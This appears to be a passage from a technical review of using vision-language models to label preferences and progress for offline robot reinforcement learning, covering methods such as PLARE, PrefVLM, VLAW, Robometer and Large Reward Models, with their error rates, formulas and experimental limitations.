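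The test with errors on similar pairs is closer to how VLMs behave than the tests with random errors. When Wang and colleagues sorted pairs by their difference in true progress, the VLM was generally more accurate and less often undecided on pairs with larger differences. Venkataraman and colleagues describe errors on similar pairs as slightly more harmful than 50% random errors but less harmful than 75%. The individual results are more uneven, since agents trained on random or medium recordings of the drawer task almost never succeeded, while those trained on random recordings of the rope task got nearly the same return as with 25% random errors.

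Errors on similar images can do more harm than the same number of errors spread at random. For example, a labeller might compare every pair once from eleven images of a drawer, numbered from 0 (closed) to 10 (fully open). If it misjudges every pair up to two positions apart and gets the rest right, 19 of the 55 labels, or 35%, are wrong. Because every pair is compared once, Bradley–Terry ranks the images by their number of wins. Images 8, 9 and 10 win eight comparisons each, so they get the same reward, and the agent gets no extra reward for opening the drawer the last fifth of the way. If the same share of errors were spread at random over all pairs, image 10 would win 6.5 comparisons on average and image 9 would win 6.2, so the fully open drawer would still tend to have the highest reward.

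Comparisons between similar images also matter more to the agent. One action usually changes the scene only slightly, so to choose between two actions, the agent needs to know which of two similar outcomes is better.

This test was probably harsher than using a real VLM, which can label a difficult pair as showing no difference and so remove it. The success rate of 0.91 from the VLM's labels on random recordings of the drawer is consistent with this. But those labels were for different images, so the comparison isn't exact.

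### How often real labellers are wrong

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) measured the accuracy of two small open VLMs. For each of seven simulated tasks, they took 100 images from expert attempts and had a VLM compare every pair in both orders. Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, chose the better image in 75% of its decisions about opening a microwave, 70% for a stove burner and 60% for a light switch. Ovis2, with 16 billion, was right 59% of the time for pressing a button and 55% for opening a window. For opening a drawer or a door, Ovis2 did no better than always choosing the image in the same position. Only the microwave labels had an error rate below 25%.

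Many of Ovis2's errors came from a bias toward the second image. On each of its four tasks, it chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, although each image appeared first as often as second. If the order of the images is random, a choice based only on position is random with respect to the task, so it weakens the learned reward without reversing it. An offline system could detect the bias by asking about each pair twice, with the images swapped the second time. This would at most double the labeling, which is done only once.

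Accuracy again predicted the agents' performance poorly. Müller and Kudenko trained agents live on the task's own sparse reward plus a reward learned as in RL-VLM-F. The learned reward helped on the window task, where accuracy was 55%, but interfered with learning on the burner task, where accuracy was 70%. A consistent mistake about one kind of image can give the agent a false goal, regardless of overall accuracy.

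Müller and Kudenko avoided this by using the learned reward r as a potential, which rewards the agent only for changes in

Φ(s) = 0.9 / [1 + exp(−r(s))]

with Φ set to zero at the end of an episode. As Ng and colleagues proved, such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, so wrong labels can slow down learning but not redefine the task. When Müller and Kudenko flipped the labels of a perfect labeller, the agent learned faster once at least 60% of the labels were right, and it still learned the task when all of them were wrong. However, the guarantee requires a true reward to which the bonus can be added. Recordings without even a success flag have none.

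RL-VLM-F can still perform poorly on some tasks with a stronger labeller. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* repeated its live training in 2026 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a far newer model than Gemini 1.0 Pro. The robot opened a drawer in 92% of test episodes, but closed a door in only 39% and pressed a button in 28%. An oracle baseline scored 86%, 100% and 88% on the same three tasks. Having fewer labelled pairs may explain part of the gap, since each run used only 728, compared with up to 20,000 for Wang and colleagues on similar tasks. Performance was also sensitive to the camera position, and finding tasks that worked took several attempts.

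The same experiments tested whether the VLM could rank three to five images at once. One ranking of five images implies ten comparisons but needs only a single query. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating them as repeated choices of the best remaining image:

P(A, then B, then C) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B) + exp R(C)] · exp R(B) / [exp R(B) + exp R(C)]

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, this order has a probability of 0.67 · 0.73, or about 49%. With the best ranking methods, the agent closed the door in 54% of episodes and pressed the button in 45%, but results varied so much between the five runs that these gains may be due to chance. Ordinary pairs did best on the drawer task.

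Single images also don't show how the robot reached the pictured state. *Robometer* (2026) reports that, on pairs of attempts that differed in quality, a model trained to compare whole videos improved preference accuracy by 27.0% over GPT-5-mini comparing only the final frames.

### Dressing an arm

The main test of the full offline pipeline was a dressing task, in which a robot already holding a garment had to pull one sleeve up a motionless arm to the shoulder. The data came from an earlier study in which the robot dressed people using a policy trained in simulation. That policy worked imperfectly in the real world, so the 485 recorded trajectories included failures. GPT-4o labelled the 4,000 image pairs.

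Venkataraman and colleagues compared the resulting policy with DP3, a diffusion policy that imitates the recorded actions and also uses point clouds. They measured the dressed ratio, the length of arm covered by the sleeve divided by the arm's total length. Each policy dressed two stand-ins for a human arm, five times in each of three garments. A trial ended after 60 steps or when the force on the robot's gripper exceeded 7 newtons.

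| Arm | Offline RL-VLM-F | DP3 |
|---|---|---|
| Manikin, similar to a human arm | About 0.9 | About 0.9 |
| Robot arm, with an unfamiliar shape and pose | 0.83 | 0.32 |

In the robot arm tests, the wearer's forearm pointed away from the body. DP3 kept moving straight ahead instead of following the forearm, and the garment often got stuck. Venkataraman and colleagues attribute the difference between DP3 and offline RL to the training objective, since DP3 imitates failed attempts along with successful ones, while offline RL favours the steps that made progress.

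That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The policies differ in their training algorithm as well as in whether they use rewards, and the experiment didn't include IQL with a constant reward, which had been an informative baseline in simulation. The equal results on the manikin suggest that the recordings were good enough for imitation on arms like those in the data. The advantage on the unfamiliar arm was measured in 15 trials per policy, with one arm in one pose.

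GPT-4o made several kinds of error in this task. From some camera angles, it failed to detect that the robot was holding the garment and treated the person as already dressed. Early in an attempt, the cloth had moved so little that it often misjudged progress. It sometimes described things that weren't in the scene, such as a clothes hanger. Its answers were noisy when two images looked alike, especially if they came from neighbouring steps.

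To reduce the noise, Venkataraman and colleagues compared only images separated by more than a minimum number of steps. This removes many of the pairs on which a VLM is least reliable, and the reward model then has to infer the order of neighbouring images from more distant ones. But images far apart in time can still look alike, since a sleeve caught on the forearm looks much the same twenty steps later. The minimum gap also doesn't correct the mistake about the camera angle, which can recur at any separation.

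## PLARE and PrefVLM: training on preference labels that are often wrong

Venkataraman and colleagues deliberately flipped labels to test how many errors their system could tolerate. Real labels can contain just as many errors. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had Gemini compare recordings of a simulated robot arm on four tasks, and 19% to 31% of its preferences were wrong. Their system, PLARE, trains the policy directly on these preferences, without a reward model. PrefVLM, which Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Preference VLM*, keeps the reward model and uses it to find labels that are probably wrong.

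### From comparisons to a policy

PLARE relies on a method that Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues developed for human labels in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL, 2023). CPL makes a different assumption about why a labeller prefers one stretch of behaviour, or segment, to another. The reward models described so far assume that the labeller compares summed rewards. Suppose the agent is at the closed fridge with the cereal in hand, and only finishing the task earns a reward. Opening the fridge and going to look for the bathtub both earn 0 at that step, so those models predict a 50–50 split, although almost any labeller would prefer opening the fridge.

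The advantage, Q − V, does separate the two actions. Under the best policy, it is 0 for opening the fridge and −0.15 for looking for the bathtub. CPL assumes that labellers compare summed advantages. This assumption is called the regret model, because a negative advantage measures how much the agent loses by not acting optimally. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that the regret model predicted people's preferences in a grid world better than summed rewards did.

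CPL then replaces the advantage with something the policy already computes. Suppose the agent gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, with strength α. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), and V is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α]

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

Q(s, a) − V(s) = α · log π(a | s)

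So the log-probability of an action can stand in for its advantage. Each segment gets a score S, and training minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the scores:

S = Σ γᵗ · α · log π(aₜ | sₜ)

loss = −log [exp S(A) / (exp S(A) + exp S(B))], where the labeller preferred A

If α is 1 and there is no discounting, exp S is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the recorded actions. If the policy gives the two actions in segment A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in segment B 0.5 and 0.1, the products are 0.2 and 0.05. The predicted chance that A is preferred is therefore 80%, and the loss is 0.22. Training lowers the loss by making the actions in A more likely relative to those in B.

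The loss depends only on the ratio of the two products, which is a problem offline. If the policy halves both products, to 0.1 and 0.025, the loss is still 0.22, but the lost probability may have moved to actions that no recording contains. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply S(B) by a factor λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, the same change raises the loss from 0.75 to 0.95, which encourages the policy to stay close to the recorded actions. The factor serves a similar purpose to the penalty in CQL.

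With unlimited labels that follow the regret model, CPL recovers the best policy. Hejna and colleagues proved that with fewer labels it still learns the best policy for some reward function, though not necessarily the intended one. A wrong label directly affects the policy by making the actions in the better segment less likely.

### How PLARE gets its labels

PLARE draws random pairs of segments from the recordings and shows Gemini the first, middle and last frames of each segment. The two prompts follow those of RL-VLM-F. The simulated data came from Hejna and colleagues and contained 2,500 attempts per task, about half of them successful. Gemini labelled 10,000 pairs for each task, which took about ten hours.

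| | Drawer Open | Sweep Into | Plate Slide | Door Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong preferences | 30% | 31% | 19% | 30% |
| "Equal" labels | 3% | 11% | 36% | 10% |
| Success rate with "equal" labels | 80.0% | 62.0% | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| Success rate without them | 82.1% | 65.5% | 56.3% | 70.9% |
| Success rates across four dropout settings | 79.5–84.9% | 63.0–65.5% | 54.0–58.7% | 62.2–70.9% |

Some of the preferences counted as wrong may reflect a different standard of judgement. Hejna and colleagues estimated the dataset's true preferences from regret, using an agent trained until it always succeeded, and Luu and colleagues presumably used those estimates as their reference. Suppose that in one segment the drawer starts almost open and the arm does nothing, while in another the arm pulls a closed drawer halfway open. The second segment has less regret, but a labeller that looks mainly at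 the last frame will prefer the first, and CPL would then teach the arm to do nothing. Luu and colleagues didn't test which standard Gemini's answers followed.

Leaving out the "equal" labels improved results by 1 to 5 points on all four tasks, and most on Plate Slide, which had the largest share of them. The gains are consistent but within the variation between training runs. As with the half votes in *Motif*, an "equal" label counts as a tie even if Gemini couldn't see the difference. *SPEAR* (2026) describes a way to avoid wasting queries on such pairs during live training, by predicting which pairs the VLM can answer and submitting only those that are also likely to be informative. Neither approach removes wrong answers that the VLM gives confidently.

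Luu and colleagues used dropout to counter these errors. It disables a random share of the policy network's units at each training step, which makes individual labels harder to memorise. The best share was 40% for Drawer Open and Plate Slide and 25% for the other two tasks. The lowest share tested was 10%, so the experiment doesn't show how PLARE performs without dropout. Dropout also can't correct a mistake that recurs across many labels, because the network can learn it without memorising individual labels.

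### PLARE against reward models

The main comparison was with an offline version of RL-VLM-F, which fitted a reward model to the same preferences and then ran IQL. Two other baselines used embedding models to reward behavior that matched a description of the task. One used CLIP on single images and the other, RoboCLIP, used a video model. The last row shows CPL trained on the true preferences.

| Method | Drawer Open | Sweep Into | Plate Slide | Door Open | Average |
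|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLARE | 84.9% | 65.5% | 58.7% | 70.9% | 70.0% |
| RL-VLM-F with IQL | 67.4% | 65.1% | 49.0% | 65.2% | 61.7% |
| CLIP with IQL | 63.0% | 62.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 59.5% |
| RoboCLIP with IQL | 69.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 61.5% | 49.3% | 39.1% | 57.5% | 51.9% |
| CPL, true preferences | 87.0% | 84.0% | 57.0% | 85.0% | 78.3% |

Gemini's error rate was about 30% on three of the tasks, but the effect on CPL varied. When trained on Gemini's preferences instead of the true ones, CPL scored 2 points lower on Drawer Open, 14 lower on Door Open and 18 lower on Sweep Into.

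PLARE's lead over RL-VLM-F is probably somewhat inflated. Luu and colleagues suggest that the reward model would have needed more tuning, but they tuned PLARE's dropout separately for each task, based on its success rate. With dropout fixed at 25% for every task, PLARE averages 68.7%, still 7 points ahead. Every figure is also an average over a method's best period of training. An engineer with only recordings could not choose the dropout setting or the best period this way, because both choices require testing the policy.

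PLARE trained in 0.4 hours instead of 1.3 and used a fifth of the parameters. The time saved is minor compared with ten hours of labelling.

In the real-robot test, a Sawyer arm had to lift a banana off a plate and open a drawer. Luu and colleagues recorded 100 attempts by keyboard control, about 60% of them successful, and Gemini labelled 1,000 pairs. PLARE had the highest success rates, ahead of RL-VLM-F, while RoboCLIP learned a little and CLIP failed completely. Each method had only ten trials, so small differences mean little. The CLIP baseline may also contain a mistake, because its printed task description for the real drawer is "the door of the safe is opened". If CLIP received that text, its failure on the drawer is not evidence against CLIP.

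### What a reward model is good for

An engineer can inspect a reward model before training or running a policy, for instance by plotting its output along an expert trajectory, as Wang and colleagues did. PLARE's policy implies an advantage, α · log π(a | s), but this only compares actions within one situation, so it can't show whether the labels rank an open drawer above a closed one.

PLARE also learns only from segments that appear in a labelled pair. A reward model that takes images as input may still work on a robot with a different arm, but PLARE's comparisons refer to the original arm's actions.

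CPL also requires the labeller's preferences to account for later consequences because, unlike IQL, it has no value function. Three frames may not be enough for the labeller to do that.

### Sorting labels by how surprising they are

PrefVLM also uses its reward model to check the labels. The labels come from LIV, an embedding model like CLIP, which scores how well each image matches a description such as "Push and open a window". PrefVLM adds up these scores over 50 steps and labels the segment with the higher total as preferred. These labels are easy to produce but poor, and agents trained on them alone achieved no meaningful success.

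The filter comes from Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the exceptions. Early in training, a label that contradicts the reward model is therefore more likely to be wrong than one that agrees with it. The filter measures the contradiction as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a definite label is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss:

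D = −log P(the option the labeller chose)

Suppose that every correct label has a loss of at most ρ. The reward model then gives the right option a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the wrong one. A wrong label must therefore have a divergence of at least

−log(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2

This is the basis of the lower threshold. Cheng and colleagues add a margin for unfamiliar behaviour, and the upper threshold is fixed:

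lower = −log ρ + 0.5 · ρ + β · s

upper = 3 · log 10 ≈ 6.9

Here s is the standard deviation of the divergences, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. The true ρ is unknown, so the filter substitutes the largest loss among the labels it accepted at the last update. The calculation therefore depends on which labels the filter accepted earlier.

PrefVLM uses labels below the lower threshold unchanged and reverses those above the upper one, where the reward model gave the labeller's choice a probability under 0.001. Labels in between are candidates for a human check. If ρ is 0.5 and s is 0.8, the lower threshold is 3.3 early in training and 1.7 later.

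| Reward model's probability for the labeller's choice | Divergence | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Trusted | Trusted |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | Trusted | Human check |
| 0.02 | 3.9 | Human check | Human check |
| 0.0005 | 7.6 | Reversed | Reversed |

Cheng and colleagues tested the filter on labels with random errors, without setting aside a band of labels for humans. With 30% of labels wrong, a simulated robot pressed a button in 80.0% of attempts, compared with 22.0% for PEBBLE, the method they built on. The success rate was 51.4% without reversing labels and 35.1% without the lower threshold. In another test, five students who knew nothing about robotics gave 100 labels for a backflip. Nearly 40% of the labels were wrong, but the simulated robot still learned to do consecutive backflips.

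### How much human labelling it saves

Ghosh and colleagues tested PrefVLM on five simulated tasks with doors, drawers and windows. With 1,000 human labels, it performed as well as or better than PEBBLE did with 2,000. The human labels train both the reward model and two small layers on top of LIV, so the labeller improves too. When the researchers started a new task with layers already trained on a related one, such as drawer closing with layers from door closing, 500 human labels were enough, a quarter of the number PEBBLE used.

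Choosing pairs at random for human labelling also worked fairly well and beat PEBBLE with the same number of human labels, but did worse than the filter. Without any human labels, the filter did not significantly improve performance. The reward model had learned from bad labels, and filtering by its predictions amplified the errors.

The follow-up system, ROVED, lets a large VLM replace the human. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROVED needed 50% to 80% fewer of these more expensive labels across eight tasks. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the labeler, ROVED did as well with 10,000 queries as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000, which saves about 14 hours at roughly five seconds per query.

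In all these experiments, training was live. The agent kept acting, and every 3,000 steps the system drew 128 new pairs from its recent behaviour. The margin β · s, which shrinks over time, allows for new behaviour that can make correct labels look surprising. *RIME* also trains its reward model in advance on a bonus for exploring, which makes sense only for an agent that can explore. The central test doesn't need live training, because it compares a label with a prediction, and both are available offline. The recorded actions and images that PrefVLM uses to adapt LIV to the robot's movements are also available offline. An offline version could label every pair first, fit a reward model, and send the middle band to a person in one batch, but the experiments didn't test how well that would work.

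### Mistakes that look clean

The filter finds labels that disagree with the reward model, but the reward model has learned from those same labels. Suppose the robot's arm sometimes hides the drawer, and the labeller then prefers the wrong segment nine times out of ten. For these pairs, the reward model will learn to predict the wrong answer with a probability of about 0.9. Each wrong label then has a divergence of 0.1 and passes as clean, while each correct one has a divergence of 2.3. With the later threshold from the example above, only the correct labels go to a person. If the labeller is wrong every time, the filter flags none of these pairs.

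PrefVLM has some protection because it collects its first 250 human labels before the filter starts. A person could also check a random sample of the trusted labels. This would find fewer errors per check than reviewing labels in the middle band, but it could find the kind of error that the filter misses.

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested *RIME* on errors designed to get past it. They put wrong labels on the pairs where the reward model's predictions were closest to those labels. The table gives the final return of three simulated walking or running robots, first with random errors and then with the designed ones.

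| Wrong labels | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 848 / 898 | 652 / 565 | 575 / 508 |
| 20% | 633 / 822 | 555 / 531 | 328 / 432 |
| 30% | 363 / 550 | 473 / 408 | 313 / 85 |
| 40% | 120 / 217 | 309 / 26 | 102 / 79 |

Hidden errors were always more harmful than random ones for HalfCheetah and always less harmful for Walker. They may have been less harmful for Walker because a mostly correct reward model is most easily misled about segments of nearly equal quality, where a mistake does little damage. The test also differs from the hidden drawer case because its errors depended on the reward model's predictions at the time, whereas a labeller with a fixed blind spot trains the reward model on the same mistake from the start.

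Li and colleagues also compared *RIME* with three methods that have no filter, under eight kinds of error. *RIME* did not come first in 94% of the HalfCheetah tests, 63% of the Walker tests and 56% of the Quadruped tests. Filtering can therefore give worse results than using no filter when errors follow a pattern.

Errors from real VLMs seem to follow patterns. On CartPole, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL was wrong in 46% of comparisons, mostly between similar images. An agent trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. The 32-billion-parameter version was wrong in only 7% of comparisons, but its errors hurt the agent more than random ones did, with returns of −158 and −22 respectively. The result for the larger model comes from one training run, so it is weak evidence.

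### VLAW: a higher bar for "yes"

A labeller's own confidence can also serve as a filter, without a trained reward model. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used it to select training data for a real robot arm. A video model generates attempts at a task, and Qwen3-VL, a small VLM fine-tuned on real successes and failures, classifies each attempt as a success or failure from 16 frames. The policy then imitates only the accepted attempts and successful real ones, so a false positive trains it to imitate a failure.

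Guo and colleagues found that the VLM's direct answers were too optimistic, so they accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared this rule with using the direct answers on 40 trajectories they had labelled by hand.

| | Direct answer | "Yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 | 10 |
| Successes rejected | 7 | 12 |
| Failures accepted | 8 | 2 |
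| Failures rejected | 10 | 16 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 25 correct out of 40 to 26, but the share of failures among the accepted trajectories fell from 35% to 17%. The threshold removed 11 trajectories that the direct answer had accepted. Only 5 of them were successes, so a low-confidence "yes" was right only about half the time. With only 12 trajectories left, the true share of failures could be anywhere from about 2% to nearly 50%.

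After two rounds of training, the robot succeeded in an average of 86.8% of attempts across five kinds of task, compared with 75.2% when it imitated only real successes. Guo and colleagues didn't train a policy on the attempts accepted by direct answer, so it is unknown how much the threshold contributed.

The threshold also rejected more than half of the real successes. This loss is acceptable in VLAW because it generates 500 imagined attempts per task and can always generate more. With a fixed set of recordings, the discarded successes could not be replaced, and they would probably be the unusual ones that are hard for the VLM to judge.

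## RG-VLM, Robometer and Large Reward Models: scoring progress through a video

VLAW's labeller gave each attempt a single label, so VLAW discarded attempts that went wrong in the last second along with those that never got started. With a progress score for each moment, a system can keep the good part of a failed attempt. But a progress model has to be accurate throughout the video, and researchers have trained and tested most of these models on videos of successful attempts.

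### Eight frames at a time

*Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduces RG-VLM, which still scores single actions but uses images from several consecutive steps to do so. It cuts each ALFRED recording into windows of eight steps, joins the images in each window into one picture, and sends this to Gemini 1.5 Pro with the actions and the goal as text. Gemini describes the changes between images in one query and scores each action's contribution to the goal in a second. Shorter windows would need more queries, and longer ones would make the picture too large or lose detail.

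RG-VLM then used IQL to train an agent on about 73,000 recordings labelled in this way, adding a success reward for the last action in each recording. The test measured the share of each task that an agent completed, across 100 tasks of one to six subtasks. RG-VLM's agent completed 1.12 to 3.15 times as much as agents whose rewards came from the embedding models CLIP, BLIP2 or RoboCLIP. The success reward contributed to this, since an agent trained on both the scores and the success reward completed 1.14 times as much as one trained on the scores alone. When RG-VLM's agent started from a random position, the share it completed fell by 39%, compared with 50% for an agent trained on the success reward alone.

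The same experiments measured "task completion accuracy" on 500 random trajectories. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 93.4%, Qwen2-VL-72B 86.2% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 74.2%. However, the method assumes that every recording in the dataset completes its instruction. If the 500 came from this dataset, as seems likely, they were all successes, and a labeller that called everything complete would have scored 100%. The scores would then show how many successes each model recognised, but not how often it would mistake a failure for a success. The success reward relies on the same assumption, so in a dataset with failures it would also reward the end of every failed attempt.

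The windows don't overlap, so the labeller can't use anything that happened before the current window. If a window shows the agent putting a cup in a cupboard, the labeller can't tell whether the agent washed the cup first. Progress models usually take frames from the whole video up to the current moment, or at least the first frame for reference.

### Do the scores rise with the frames?

The usual test of a progress model needs no labels. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduced value-order correlation (VOC), which compares the model's scores with the order of the frames in an expert video:

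VOC = rank correlation of the scores v₁, v₂, …, v_T with the frame numbers 1, 2, …, T

It is 1 if the scores rise at every frame, around 0 if they are unrelated to the order of the frames, and −1 if they fall at every frame.

Suppose a model gives five frames the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The second and third are the wrong way round, so the ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. With d as the difference between each rank and its frame number, the standard formula gives

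1 − 6 · Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 6 · 2 / (5 · 24) = 0.9

This works because an expert's progress rises steadily. It breaks down when a robot makes a mistake and recovers, as in this invented attempt at the cereal task:

| Frame | What the video shows | Actual progress | Share of the video elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm close to the cereal box | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | Box in the gripper | 40% | 33% |
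| 3 | Box at the open fridge | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | Box on the floor | 5% | 67% |
| 5 | Box in the gripper again | 30% | 83% |
| 6 | Box in the fridge | 100% | 100% |

A model that outputs the actual progress gets a VOC of 0.37, while one that ignores the images and just counts frames gets a perfect 1. The frame counter would still get 1 if the video ended with the box on the floor.

The 2024 paper also uses VOC to find poor recordings. If the model is good, a low value suggests that the robot didn't make steady progress. A low value can therefore come from a bad model or a bad recording. The paper's method, GVL, shows the frames to a VLM in shuffled order, which makes it harder to score well by counting. Models that receive the frames in order don't have this safeguard.

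### Comparing attempts to learn from failure

*Robometer* describes a reward model built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and trained on more than a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot. In expert demonstrations, frame t of T is labelled with a progress of t/T. The model predicts a probability for each of ten progress levels, then averages the levels weighted by those probabilities.

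Failed attempts have no such labels. If a robot carries the cereal to the fridge and then drops it, its progress rises and falls, and somebody would have to judge every frame. A comparison needs much less, only that the successful attempt is better than the failed one. Robometer therefore trains on both kinds of label, along with a prediction of whether the task is complete at each frame:

loss = progress loss + preference loss + success loss

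The preference loss is −log P(the better video), as in Bradley–Terry training, but the network compares the two videos directly instead of adding up rewards. Training uses three kinds of pairs. Some contain two attempts of different quality at the same task, such as a demonstration and an unlabelled failure. Others contain videos of two different tasks, where the one that matches the instruction is preferred and the other has a target progress of 0. The third kind pairs a demonstration with a copy in which part of the video runs backwards, with progress targets that fall as the video rewinds. Every video has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

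The preference comes from a separate output of the network, so an unlabelled failure never directly changes a progress score. It changes the features that both outputs share. An ablation tested whether this is enough, using recordings from scenes that were not in the training data:

| Training | VOC | Ranking of attempts (Kendall's τ) | Final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
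| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Kendall's τ measures how well a model ranks successful, partly successful and failed attempts at the same task. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a τ of 0.31 means that about 66% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The ranking improved greatly, but VOC hardly changed. A model trained on progress alone would have looked excellent on VOC, though its final scores were only 0.08 higher for successes than for failures.

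The two measures can rank two models in opposite orders. After fine-tuning on RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections, the ordinary Qwen3-VL had a higher VOC than a Robometer that had not been fine-tuned on that data (0.73 versus 0.65), but a much lower τ (0.10 versus 0.44).

The offline experiment used two tasks on an SO-101, a robot arm absent from the training data, with a mixture of expert and poor demonstrations. Agents trained with IQL on Robometer's rewards succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as the best baseline for each task. The baselines were a success-only reward and RoboReward, a model that gives scores from 1 to 5. Robometer worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest of the three tested, which suggests that its rewards let the agent learn from the near-term effects of its actions instead of only from success at the end. Each result comes from 20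 trials of the best policy saved during training, which inflates the results, as it did for PLARE.

Robometer also detected failures fairly well without further training. On 100 recordings, 70 of them failures, its average F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. But the model takes only images as input, so a weak grip looks the same as a firm one until the object slips. An agent trained to maximise the reward may learn to exploit the model's errors.

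### Large Reward Models: repeat, shorten or discard

*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains three separate models from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. One compares two frames, one estimates progress, and one judges whether the task is complete. All the labels come from the frames' positions in time. Each training video supplies eleven frames, from the start (0.0) to the end (1.0), each labeled with the share of the video that has passed.

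On new videos, the progress model's average error was 0.30, down from 0.38 for the untuned Qwen3-VL. Both would be worse than answering 0.5 every time, which would give an average error of 0.27 if the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven labels, as in training. The errors may be high partly because a single frame contains little information about how long the video has been running.

The model was much better at ordering situations. On simulated attempts, its ordering matched the simulator's signals for 80% of pairs, and for 93% of pairs when the attempts came from a policy already trained on a learned reward. For selecting recordings, the order matters more than the exact score.

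The offline experiment used four tasks on two real robots. Wu and colleagues started with a policy trained on demonstrations and recorded 60 of its attempts at each task. For each attempt, they took five frames spread over the whole video and five from its last 60 frames, removed duplicates, and had the model score each frame. The score of the attempt was the average of its three highest frame scores:

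attempt score = average of the top three progress scores

A single misjudged frame therefore has limited influence, and a robot arm that hides the object at the end doesn't ruin the score. The training set then included the attempts with the most convincing scores several times, in full. It included other attempts with high progress only until soon after the peak, and left out those with low progress. The policy learned from this set by ordinary behaviour cloning, which gives repeated attempts more weight.

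Wu and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice on the same recordings, once with their model and once with the untuned Qwen3-VL, and tested each policy 60 times per task.

| Task | Before | Untuned Qwen3-VL | Large Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue out of its box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

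Over all 240 trials, the success rate rose from 34% to 65% with the tuned model and to 48% with the untuned one. The drawer task gives the clearest evidence that bad labels can make a policy worse. The policy trained on the untuned model's choices succeeded in 11 trials there, compared with 28 for the original policy. The tuned model's gains on the can and drawer tasks were 12 and 15 points, each less than two standard errors, but the policy trained on its choices did better than the original on all four tasks.

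On the tissue task, both scorers raised success from 5 trials in 60 to more than 50, so almost any reasonable selection of attempts may have been enough. The experiment did not include a policy that imitated all 60 attempts equally, or one that imitated only the attempts a person had marked as successes. Without these comparisons, it is hard to separate the contribution of the scores from the effect of extra training on the robot's own attempts.

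Averaging the top three scores also hides late failures. A robot that lifts the giraffe over the bowl, holds it there for three of the sampled frames and then drops it on the table gets the same score as one that stops at that height. The shortened version of the attempt would leave out most of the failure, but training on the full attempt would teach the policy to drop the giraffe.

### Labels that stall but never fall

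Labels based on time treat a minute of failed grasping as a minute of progress. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*, replaced them with labels based on subtasks. A large VLM divided about 400,000 recordings into steps, and each step received a share of the total progress in proportion to its weight:

weight = number of steps × (length of the step / length of the video), kept between 0.75 and 1.25

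Suppose a video has four steps, and the robot spends 70% of the time on one of them and 10% on each of the others. The limits reduce the long step's weight from 2.8 to 1.25 and raise each of the other weights from 0.4 to 0.75. The long step then accounts for 36% of the progress instead of 70%. Within a step, progress increases according to how much the picture changes, so it nearly stops while the robot waits.

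On videos from datasets like those in its training data, ProcVLM had a VOC of 0.81, compared with 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the label adds up changes that are never negative, so it can't go down. If a box falls to the floor, the image changes considerably, and the formula counts this as progress.

### Dropping the object and picking it up again

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that tests on steady, successful demonstrations can't show whether a model recognises real progress or only elapsed time. Models need tests on failures, reversals, pauses and recoveries. Work from October and November 2026 provided several such tests.

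Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, recorded a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. Their dataset, ReSTEP, has 3,156 recordings, of which 263 contain mistakes such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong. During a mistake, the progress label falls by β per frame:

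β = min(α, v / L)

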